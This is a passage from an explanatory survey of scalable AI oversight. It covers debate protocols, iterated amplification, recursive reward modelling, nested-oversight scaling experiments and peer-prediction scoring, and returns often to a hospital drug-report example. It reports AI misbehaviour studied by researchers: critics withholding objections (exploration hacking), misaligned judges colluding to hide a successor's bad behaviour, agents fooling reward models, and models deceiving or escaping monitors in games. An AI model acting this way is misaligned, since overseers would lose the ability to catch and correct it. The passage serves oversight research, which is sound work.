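Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule that combines the answers to the sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

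1. The prover answers the question.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If the rule applied to these answers doesn't give the prover's earlier answer, the prover loses.
3. The critic calculates how easily errors in the sub-claims could reverse the result. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The prover must now defend its answer to that sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
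5. After d rounds, a person answers the remaining question. The prover wins if its answer matches.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. At most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the prover's 66 answers are false. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random, without having read any of the papers, has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false answer.

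If the prover has to defend a false answer about a paper, it must split that claim too, for instance into 99 statements about the paper's data and methods. If it again says that two thirds of them hold, the critic again has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over three rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/4³, or 1/64. Running the whole debate 293 times raises the chance of catching the prover at least once to 99%. Each run requires one human judgment, while the full tree of sub-claims has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. At ten minutes per judgment, the 293 runs take 49 hours of human time, compared with about 160,000 hours for the full tree.

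An honest prover wins every run if its argument is good enough. For that, the prover must be able to answer every sub-claim it might have to defend, and each split must stay within the limit.

The saving depends heavily on the size of the majority. The table uses exact fractions, so the row for 66 papers shows 268 runs. Rounding the sensitivity up to 4 would give 293.

| Papers the prover counts as supporting, out of 99 | False answers needed | Sensitivity | Runs for 99% detection over three rounds |
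|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 | 47 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 3,500 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

With 50 papers out of 99, a single false answer is enough to change the conclusion, so the critic may have to check all 50. If the limit is 4, the prover loses in step 3 even when its claim is true. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgments deserves suspicion.

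The sensitivity in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would reverse the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, any reversal requires at least 17 errors among the 66 papers, so the sub-claim for each of those papers gets a weight of 1/17 and all other sub-claims get zero. The sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. The critic draws sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If the prover's answer is false, its errors have a weight of at least 1 out of 3.9, so the critic has at least about a one in four chance of drawing an error. Applied to the correct answers, this measure equals the ρ in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols accept the same arguments.

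The protocol doesn't check whether the 99 papers are the right ones. If the prover chooses which papers to list, its answers can all be true and its conclusion still false. To prevent this, Li and colleagues require each split to be easy for a person to verify, so that correct answers to the sub-claims guarantee a correct answer to the claim. For a vote of the literature, someone has to confirm that the list of papers is complete.

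### What the guarantees cover

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee, so the prover's few wrong answers could include every question about one particular drug. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee, so each run catches any given false claim, including one about that drug, with a probability of at least 1/64. The hospital needs a worst-case guarantee because it is checking one report.

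The two protocols also place different demands on training. The theorem about prover-estimator debate describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every dishonest prover there is an estimator that limits its winnings, but a different prover may require a different estimator. The estimator therefore has to adapt whenever training changes the prover, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover. In the newer protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. The critic's weights depend only on the argument it is given, so they remain valid when the prover changes.

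Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can do much better on the same argument. Suppose the sensitivity is at least 4 at every split, there are three rounds, and the questions at the bottom are all different. Any checker that is right 99% of the time then needs at least 63 answers from the oracle, compared with 293 in the protocol. This is because, however a checker spreads m questions over the tree, some set of answers would reverse the result if they changed, and the checker has at most an m/64 chance of asking about any of them. The bound holds even if the checker sees the entire tree of sub-claims in advance.

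The bound counts the critic's queries to the oracle as well as the judge's. A critic that can already predict all of the pharmacologist's answers may be able to go straight to the false one, as in doubly-efficient debate, so that the pharmacologist has to answer only one question. But the critic may have had to search the whole tree to find it. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past this limit by exploiting the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or by using some structure in human judgment.

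### Sensitivity compared with ε-robustness

An ε-robust rule, which tolerates any fraction ε of wrong answers, has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε, so a 5%-robust rule has a sensitivity of at most 20. A sensitivity of at most 1/ε doesn't guarantee that a rule is ε-robust, because robustness counts every answer equally while sensitivity allows unequal weights.

The difference is largest when one answer matters much more than the rest. Suppose a conclusion requires that the trials used comparable doses and that at least 50 of 98 papers support it. The prover says that the doses were comparable and that 66 papers support the conclusion. One false answer about the doses can reverse the conclusion, so the computation isn't even 2% robust. A spot check that treats all answers alike would have to cover all 99 for a 99% chance of finding that error. With a weight of 1 on the doses and 1/17 on each of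 the 66 papers, the total is only 4.9, and 21 weighted draws are enough. The pharmacologist who sampled only the rejected trials, and always checked the choice of outcome, was already using unequal weights.

In the three-round example, a prover that wrote out the whole tree would need false answers to at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 bottom-level questions, about 0.5%, to support the false claim. Uniform spot checks would need around 900 human judgments, while the weighted debate needs fewer than 300. In the debate, the prover also writes only 297 answers per run instead of nearly a million.

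Debate doesn't always take less work. The work multiplies with each round, while the number of human judgments in the hash-tree protocol depends only on ε. Li and colleagues consider the two approaches incomparable because Chen and colleagues' approach needs a description of the whole computation before the check begins, while debate lets the prover work out the argument as it goes. Neither approach helps with a proof in which every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a program such as Lean to check the mathematical steps and debate to handle the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

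### Will either AI tell the truth?

Chen and colleagues find the assumption of a truthful debater particularly worrying. Irving and colleagues don't assume that either AI starts out truthful. They expect training to make both truthful if lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an AI that lies will then lose to an opponent that exposes it. Nobody assigns the AIs sides, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and using two copies of the same model keeps them evenly matched. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether lying is harder in a given setting. They draw some confidence from Go, where AIs became superhuman by playing against themselves and a novice can tell who won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* acknowledges that few problems take the form of such a game.

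Even if honesty is the winning strategy in the end, training may not settle on it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both AIs become honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose for a while to an AI that starts lying again. Rewarding both AIs for appearing honest would make this worse, because they could agree on a consistent set of lies, so one AI's gain must be the other's loss.

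An AI might also avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic could always withhold certain objections to keep people from learning about them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They suggest, among other things, freezing the prover and continuing to train the critic. If the prover's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back.

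The protocol of Li and colleagues largely avoids the problem for stable arguments. The critic only has to calculate weights and draw sub-claims at random, and a short program can do both for a majority vote. The overseer can run that program herself, so she doesn't need a truthful critic, or even a second AI. A critic that can find the flaw can save her most of the 293 runs by going straight to it.

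When one false judgment can reverse the result, the overseer depends on the critic's honesty, because checking judgments at random will probably miss the false one. The argument that incentives keep the critic honest is then only as strong as the critic's training. A hospital that asks two ready-made AIs to debate a drug report doesn't train either of them, and the critic may raise no objection simply because its developer never rewarded it for finding errors in drug reports.

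## Strengthening the overseer in stages

When one false judgment can reverse the drug report's conclusion, the pharmacologist depends on how well someone trained the critic. But whoever trains the critic has to judge its objections, which may be as hard as judging the report. Recursive proposals are meant to avoid this problem. A person first trains an AI on tasks she can judge unaided. That AI then helps her judge harder tasks, so she can train a stronger AI, which becomes her helper in the next stage.

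### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. In this method, an AI learns to imitate a team that consists of a person and several copies of the AI itself. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, breaks it into subquestions and sends each one to a copy of the AI. She combines the replies into an answer, and a program records her decisions.
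2. A second model learns from these records to predict which subquestions she would ask and how she would combine the replies.
3. The second model takes her place and, with copies of the AI, answers many more questions.
4. The AI trains on these answers until it can produce them directly, without the subquestions.

At first the AI's replies are useless, and the person can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. Once the AI has learned those answers, she can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, and the AI learns those answers in turn. The way she splits questions and combines replies sets the standard for a good answer, so nobody has to supply correct answers to the hard questions.

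The researchers tried this on five artificial problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 positions to another, and the AI has to work out where an item ends up after a given number of moves. To find its position after 40 moves, the team asks where it is after 20, and then where an item starting from there ends up after 20 more. The AI learned all five problems at most modestly slower than a model trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It learned from 6,000 to 24,000 worked decompositions per problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples.

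The experiments show that this kind of training can be stable, but a short program split the tasks, so they don't show that people can do the splitting. Christiano and colleagues expect that many real tasks will split well enough, since the team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy, the AI can still learn from them. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, some copies could estimate costs while others forecast ridership or look for risks, and a person would weigh the results.

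The finished AI doesn't keep the decomposition and may reach its answers in a completely different way, so an overseer who receives only the answer has no subanswers to sample. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with a safeguard, in which the person, with the AI's help, also inspects the AI itself at intervals during training.

### Recursive reward modelling

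*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method in which the AI learns from scores. A reward model learns from a person's feedback to predict how she would rate an output.

1. The person rates outputs she can judge alone. A reward model learns from her ratings, and the first AI trains to score highly on it.
2. She rates harder outputs with the first AI's help. A new reward model learns from these assisted ratings, and the second AI trains on its scores.
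3. The second AI helps her rate the outputs of a third, and so on.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that writes fantasy novels. A user would have to read a whole book to rate it, so her helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and she can train an AI to do it the same way.

Iterated amplification teaches the AI answers that the team can already produce. With recursive reward modelling, the AI may find answers that nobody on the team could have produced, as long as the team can recognise a good one. This works only if judging an output is easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues assume is true of many tasks. They note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" may take as much work as answering the question. Asking the AI to explain its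 answer usually makes checking the easier task again.

An AI that searches for high scores may also find outputs that fool the reward model. In an Atari experiment that the paper reproduces, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. The person therefore has to keep rating new outputs during training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that recursive reward modelling hands part of the person's judgment to learned evaluators, and says it is too early to rank the method against debate for AI agents in real use.

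### Can people judge a whole from its parts?

Both methods assume that the person can split a task into parts and judge the whole from those parts. Leike and colleagues add that the parts must cover everything that matters. If the helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks for plagiarism, the next AI may learn to copy other novels. They suggest having one AI propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. For debate, Li and colleagues also limit how easily wrong answers about the parts can reverse the conclusion.

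William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument together when each sees only one step of it, a method they call factored evaluation. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations as counter-evidence. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

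Judges who saw a claim without evidence were right about 20 of 51 claims, no better than guessing. When the argument included subclaims, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Accepted claims were therefore usually true, but the procedure rejected more than half of the true claims.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the results. With other cut-offs, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from about 90% to 60%. The experiment also did not establish that longer arguments help. Accuracy was 69% with subclaims and 65% with quotations alone, and the experiment tested too few claims to show that such a small difference was real.

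At one cut-off, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim in the study was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show that something is absent. Some true claims failed because a whole review conveyed praise that no short passage contained.

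Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a similar concern about AIs that divide a task. An AI working on a small part may not know the wider aims, and the AI that combines the parts may not know how the others reached their results. A helper that checks only whether each migraine trial lasted six weeks has no reason to mention that they all excluded people over seventy.

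### Trusting the helper

Even when the task is split well, the person has to trust the helper's answers. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for doing so to a proof by induction. If the first AI is trustworthy, and a trustworthy helper always leads to a trustworthy successor, then every AI in the chain is trustworthy.

Developers could use the previous generation of AI, which they have already aligned, to judge the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this bootstrapping and expects it to work well if training has succeeded, because the judge will then try to judge well. It offers less protection if training has failed, because a misaligned judge could choose not to report the new AI's bad behaviour. The paper therefore recommends separate measures against collusion.

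An honest helper can still lack evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a stack of AI helpers acting as judges, each of which sees only what the one below passes on. The paper proves that no helper in the stack can distinguish two cases that look the same to the first. If the first helper receives a drug report without the forty unfavourable trials, adding more helpers won't recover those trials. The proof doesn't cover a helper with its own source of information, such as the trial registry.

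*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise warns that reviews that depend on one another can weaken oversight as AI systems improve their successors, and recommends independent review. The hospital could, for example, ask a pharmacologist who has never seen the helper's summaries to assess a few of the same trials.

### Knowing what the AI knew

The most ambitious target for the helpers is what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls informed oversight. Under this standard, the overseer knows everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and she endorses the output only if doing so is correct. Meeting both conditions would rule out misalignment, which the paper defines as an AI knowingly causing harm that its developers did not intend.

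The paper uses "knew" to cover all the information in the AI, including habits from training that the AI can't describe, much as a person may have an unconscious bias. If an AI has learned that raters prefer drug reports with fewer unfavourable trials, it knows this in the paper's sense, even if it never mentions the preference when it explains its choices.

The paper also sets a more modest goal, amplified oversight, which concerns one output at a time. The person's feedback on that output should be as good as if she understood all the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are all attempts at this. Most of them rely on the AI explaining itself, but an AI may have good reasons that nobody can put into words, such as a statistical pattern it has learned from millions of cases.

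Informed oversight would still miss any harm that the AI didn't know about. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not foresee. A medical AI might also give bad advice because it sees only the digital records, and the staff pass on important facts by word of mouth. With the drug report, informed oversight would expose an AI that knowingly left out forty trials, but it wouldn't reveal trials that the manufacturer never registered.

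The paper classes these harms as mistakes and describes them as fairly unlikely to be severe, except in military use or in research that could produce dangerous technology. Where the stakes are high, it recommends keeping AI out of the most dangerous settings, having a separate system verify each action before the AI carries it out, and introducing new systems gradually.

### How errors add up

If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

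Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow from stage to stage or whether training could correct them, for instance by having several AIs check one another's work. On the artificial problems that Christiano and colleagues used, the team was slightly less accurate at each new level of difficulty than the AI had been at the level below, because the team needed several correct subanswers at once. If each answer requires two correct subanswers and the simplest answers are 99% accurate, accuracy falls to about 72% after five levels unless something corrects the errors.

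More stages also help, because each overseer then faces an AI that is only a little stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and one time in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

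The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, and compared these ratings with its general ability rating, which is based on people's votes between chatbots. They then estimated the chance that an overseer using the best number of stages for each game would successfully oversee an AI whose general rating is 400 points higher than its own.

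| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

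To find the best number of stages, Engels and colleagues divided the gap in general ability into n equal steps. The overseer plays an AI one step above it, that AI oversees the next, and the chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. For each n from 1 to 20, they multiplied the chances of winning at each step, and they chose the n with the highest product.

Suppose the gap is 800 points, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The table compares a game that gives the overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent with one that gives neither side an advantage.

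| Stages | Success if the overseer has a 600-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

With four stages, each opponent is 200 points more capable than its overseer. In the first game the overseer still has a 400-point advantage, so it wins each stage 91% of the time and all four 68% of the time. With eight stages, the overseer is more likely to win each stage but has to win more of them. In the second game the overseer is always behind, so every added stage lowers its chance of winning them all.

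Nesting therefore helps when, for two equally able AIs, overseeing is easier than evading oversight. If the overseer's advantage is very large and both sides gain equally from ability, the best plan approaches one stage for every 174 points. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gains more from added ability, so the overseer's advantage disappears higher up the chain. There, two stages work best for a middle range of gaps, and one stage works best for larger gaps.

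A judge who guesses in Debate would be right 50% of the time, so the 51.7% success rate shows almost no oversight, even though it looks far better than the other games' rates. The general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap depend on trends continuing beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to do so.

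More importantly for recursive oversight, Engels and colleagues ran only single stages, so no AI that lost to an overseer then oversaw a stronger one. Multiplying the results assumes that the stages are independent and that catching an AI's deception makes it a trustworthy overseer. The second assumption is much harder to meet. An auditor that finds a back door in a program knows not to run the program, but still has to turn the AI that wrote it into a reliable auditor.

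### Evidence that depends on the same assumption

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. If each generation of AI does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe, someone has to combine many uncertain findings into one probability, and the findings may all be wrong for the same reason.

In one example, an AI writes ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the successor is initially as likely to be safe as not, and that each favourable result is twice as likely if the successor is safe than if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of AI behaviour, and one favourable result guarantees the other nine, they provide only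 as much evidence as one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, or 67%. An overall assessment that treats the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident, even if the strength of evidence reported in each paper is correct.

Such links can arise because the AI researchers share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, or the studies use the same methods. Comparing papers two at a time can miss them. For example, if one study reports a coin toss, another reports a second toss, and a third reports whether the two tosses match, no single result helps predict another, but any two determine the third.

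Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate have no good way to recombine evidence of this kind. Debate, for example, usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if the parts are true. Here each part yields only a probability, and the overseer also has to know how the probabilities depend on one another. Some parts will also remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

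Prover-estimator debate is a partial answer, because its estimator has to state how the sub-claims depend on one another. But the debate ends with a person settling a small question, and nobody can yet settle whether a theory of AI behaviour will hold for the next generation of models. Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, written in 2025 before this objection appeared. He expected automated researchers to do a huge amount of experimental work to test and improve scalable oversight. They might well find better ways to combine evidence, but someone would then have to combine the results of their experiments.

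One remedy Bowkis and colleagues suggest is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which researchers could score by how well another AI predicts the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer studies to check and fewer links to trace. Asking an AI to pick the most important existing papers would be easier, but the result would then depend on that AI's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether AIs can forecast groups of related events. The outcomes would eventually show whether the AIs understood how the events were connected.

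### A chain compared with a single check

Zhang and colleagues distinguish iterated amplification, which produces a training signal, from a check that decides whether to accept one answer. The two require the overseer to trust different things. If the drug report's conclusion is 5%-robust, the pharmacologist's 90 random checks limit the chance of accepting a false result to about 1%, however the developer trained the AI. Provided she makes no mistakes, she needs only her own answers and a record that the AI can no longer change.

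Now suppose a helper from an earlier stage answers the 90 questions for her, and there is a 10% chance that the helper has the same blind spot as the AI that wrote the report and would miss all of that AI's false answers. Her chance of accepting a false report is then at least 10%. Asking the helper 900 questions wouldn't bring it below 10%. She could discover the blind spot only by answering some of the questions herself or by using a source that doesn't share it.

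Repeating a sound check makes false acceptance less likely, but each stage added to a chain is another place where the chain can fail. The damage from a failed stage also lasts longer. If the pharmacologist doubts a check, she can draw a new sample, but a flawed helper may already have influenced the training of every later AI. To be able to undo this, a developer has to keep a copy of the AI from each stage and a set of questions that people answered without AI help. The developer can then test the copies on those questions to find the first stage that went wrong, and retrain from there.

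## Scoring answers that nobody can check directly

Sampling, debate and recursive oversight all end with someone on the overseer's side answering a question herself, but sometimes nobody there can answer any of the questions. Suppose the hospital wants evidence from 2,000 patient files, and privacy law lets AIs read the files but bars the pharmacologist from doing so. Several AIs report, for each patient, whether the drug made migraines less frequent. She can't check any of the answers, so she can only compare the reports with one another.

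Websites that collect product reviews can't check them directly either, so economists developed a method for these sites called peer prediction. It scores a review by how well it predicts another review of the same product.

### Why rewarding agreement isn't enough

The obvious rule, rewarding reporters who agree, fails because it can encourage them to lie, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a poor one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience should still put the chance that the next buyer has a good one at 54%. If a website rewards her for agreeing with the next buyer, she does best by reporting a good experience.

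Miller and colleagues turn each report into a forecast instead. A report of "bad" implies a 54% chance that the next buyer reports "good", while a report of "good" implies 71%. The website scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next buyer's report. After a bad experience, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false "good" scores −0.75. A forecast scores highest on average when it gives the true probabilities, so no buyer gains by lying if the others are honest. However, the website needs all these probabilities in advance, and two buyers of the same product must make independent errors.

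*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removed the need to know the probabilities for yes-or-no questions by using many items. The score is the rate at which two reporters agree on the same items minus the rate expected by chance, estimated from how often each says yes on other items. Two AIs that always say yes agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they score zero.

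Suppose the drug helped half the patients, and two AIs each judge 80% of the files correctly, with independent errors. Both are correct on 64% of the files and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Chance agreement would be 50%, so they score 18 points. If the drug had helped 90% of the patients, the AIs would still agree on 68% of the files, but chance agreement would be 61.5%, so they would score only 6.5 points. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so the pharmacologist can't use scores from different sets of files to compare accuracy.

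### Why distorting a report lowers its score

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) generalizes these rules. Each reporter's reward is the mutual information between her report and another reporter's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other and is zero if they are unrelated.

By the data processing inequality, altering a report without going back to the source cannot increase its mutual information with another report. If an AI scrambles its answers by some rule, anyone with the original answers could apply the same rule and predict a second AI's report just as well, so the originals must hold at least as much information about that report. In the example, an AI that reverses one answer in ten at random judges 74% of the files correctly instead of 80%. It then agrees with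 the other AI on 64.4% of them, and its score falls from 18 points to 14.4.

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) states that the inequality applies only if the reporter makes the changes independently of the other report. It doesn't apply if both AIs base their changes on something they can both see. A consistent reversal also carries no penalty, because if both AIs swap yes and no, they agree exactly as often as before. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful scoring rule can always reward honesty more than such a reversal unless it uses prior knowledge about the reports. The pharmacologist could use a few files with known answers to tell whether the AIs' answers are reversed.

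The overseer also sees only a sample of reports, so she has to estimate the mutual information. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds if her estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

Written reports almost never match word for word, so agreement is harder to count. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses an AI critic to classify whether two reports describe the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the critic classifies correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it classifies correctly, minus 1. A critic that correctly classifies 85% of same-source pairs and 90% of different-source pairs gives a score of 0.75, and one that guesses gives zero.

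This score is a lower bound on the total variation distance between matched and mismatched pairs, a form of mutual information that never exceeds 1. Robertson and Koyejo chose it because large amounts of ordinary mutual information are hard to certify from a sample. They prove that with 100 pairs, no method that assumes nothing about how reports vary can reliably certify more than about 19 bits, even if the reports share hundreds. Doubling the sample adds only two bits. For total variation, the limit with 100 pairs is above 0.99999, so it barely restricts the score, though a particular critic may still fall well short of it.

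They tested the method on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each source, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 reports under different instructions. Some instructions were to be faithful or to change only the style, and others were to distort the content or make little effort. The same model then served either as the critic or as an ordinary judge of quality.

The critic's scores clearly separated the good-faith reports from the others on all ten datasets. The judge's scores did so on nine when it had the source and on four when it didn't. Without the source, it scored the bad reports higher on three. On nine datasets, the critic scored a pair of good-faith reports above a pair with one good-faith and one bad report 70% to 77% of the time. On peer reviews, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

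Robertson and Koyejo also disguised summaries of Reddit posts with changes such as altered capitalization and inserted tags. The critic's success rate fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while a judge that could see the source succeeded between 54% and 67% of the time. The disguises slightly raised the critic's raw scores, which is possible because the data processing inequality limits the information the reports actually share but not the critic's estimate of it.

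The results for news summaries show both the strength of the method and its main weakness.

| Summary | Critic's score | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Faithful | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Altered facts | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Invented conspiracy theory | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Little effort | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The judge preferred a conspiracy theory to a person's summary by a wide margin. The critic scored the person's summary higher, but only by 0.64 to 0.62. A summary with an invented plot can still contain enough names and places to identify the article. Peer reviews with manipulated results scored 0.89, and faithful ones scored 0.90. Robertson and Koyejo accept that the score measures information shared with other reports, not correctness. They also did not test an AI that packs its report with recognisable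 details to raise its score. Because one model wrote all the reports, the experiment can't show how well the method works when every reporter makes the same mistake.

### When the reporters are much stronger than the overseer

An overseer who compares reports doesn't need to know the answers, so peer prediction might work even when the AIs are far ahead of her. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested this with a small language model, which they call the expert, in place of the overseer:

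1. Several AIs answer the same question.
2. The expert estimates how likely one AI is to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads a second AI's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The second AI gains the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. The process repeats for every pair.

If the second answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, its author gains log 4. If it lowers the probability to 5%, its author loses log 2.

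In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

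The researchers also gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions, and measured how well the scores separated the honest copies from the deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone hardly needs a witness, but one who can't will predict much better after honest testimony and much worse after a lie, so the difference between honest and deceptive scores grows.

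The scores can be less accurate when the expert is stronger, so a strong overseer may do better to judge answers directly. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, about as large as the largest models it was scoring, the correlation was −0.16, while a direct judge of that size reached 0.24. But larger experts don't always do worse. Across 36 pairings of expert and model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, and the best result came from an expert larger than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

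The results also varied by subject. The correlation between a topic's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where topics with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy.

In the theory behind the method, honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues extend this to differing beliefs, provided the pools of AIs and experts are representative and large, and they may have to be very large. Suppose the two constants that measure how much beliefs vary add up to 2, and each question has four possible answers. To be 95% sure that no AI can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the theorem requires about 1,500 AIs and as many experts. The training experiment used four AIs and one expert.

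Both theorems cover the case where one AI lies and the others are honest. When two or three of four AIs were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive AIs higher scores than the honest ones. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert still gave the honest AIs higher scores when two of the four were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

### When a shared cue beats the truth

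AIs can agree for the wrong reason without planning to deceive. Suppose half of the patient files are longer than ten pages, and length has nothing to do with whether the drug worked. Two AIs answer yes for long files and no for short ones, each departing from this rule at random 5% of the time. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the files, which is 40.5 points above chance. Two honest AIs that are each right 80% of the time score only 18 points. The AIs that answer by length get more than twice the reward, even though their answers contain no information about the drug.

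Neither AI would gain by switching to honest reports on its own. Its reports would agree with the other AI's length-based reports on 50% of the files, so both AIs would score zero.

For a high score to be evidence of truth, three conditions therefore have to hold:

- The AIs' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.
- The AIs don't coordinate their answers, whether by communicating or by following a common rule.
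- The truth is the strongest signal they share, so that reporting anything else would produce less agreement.

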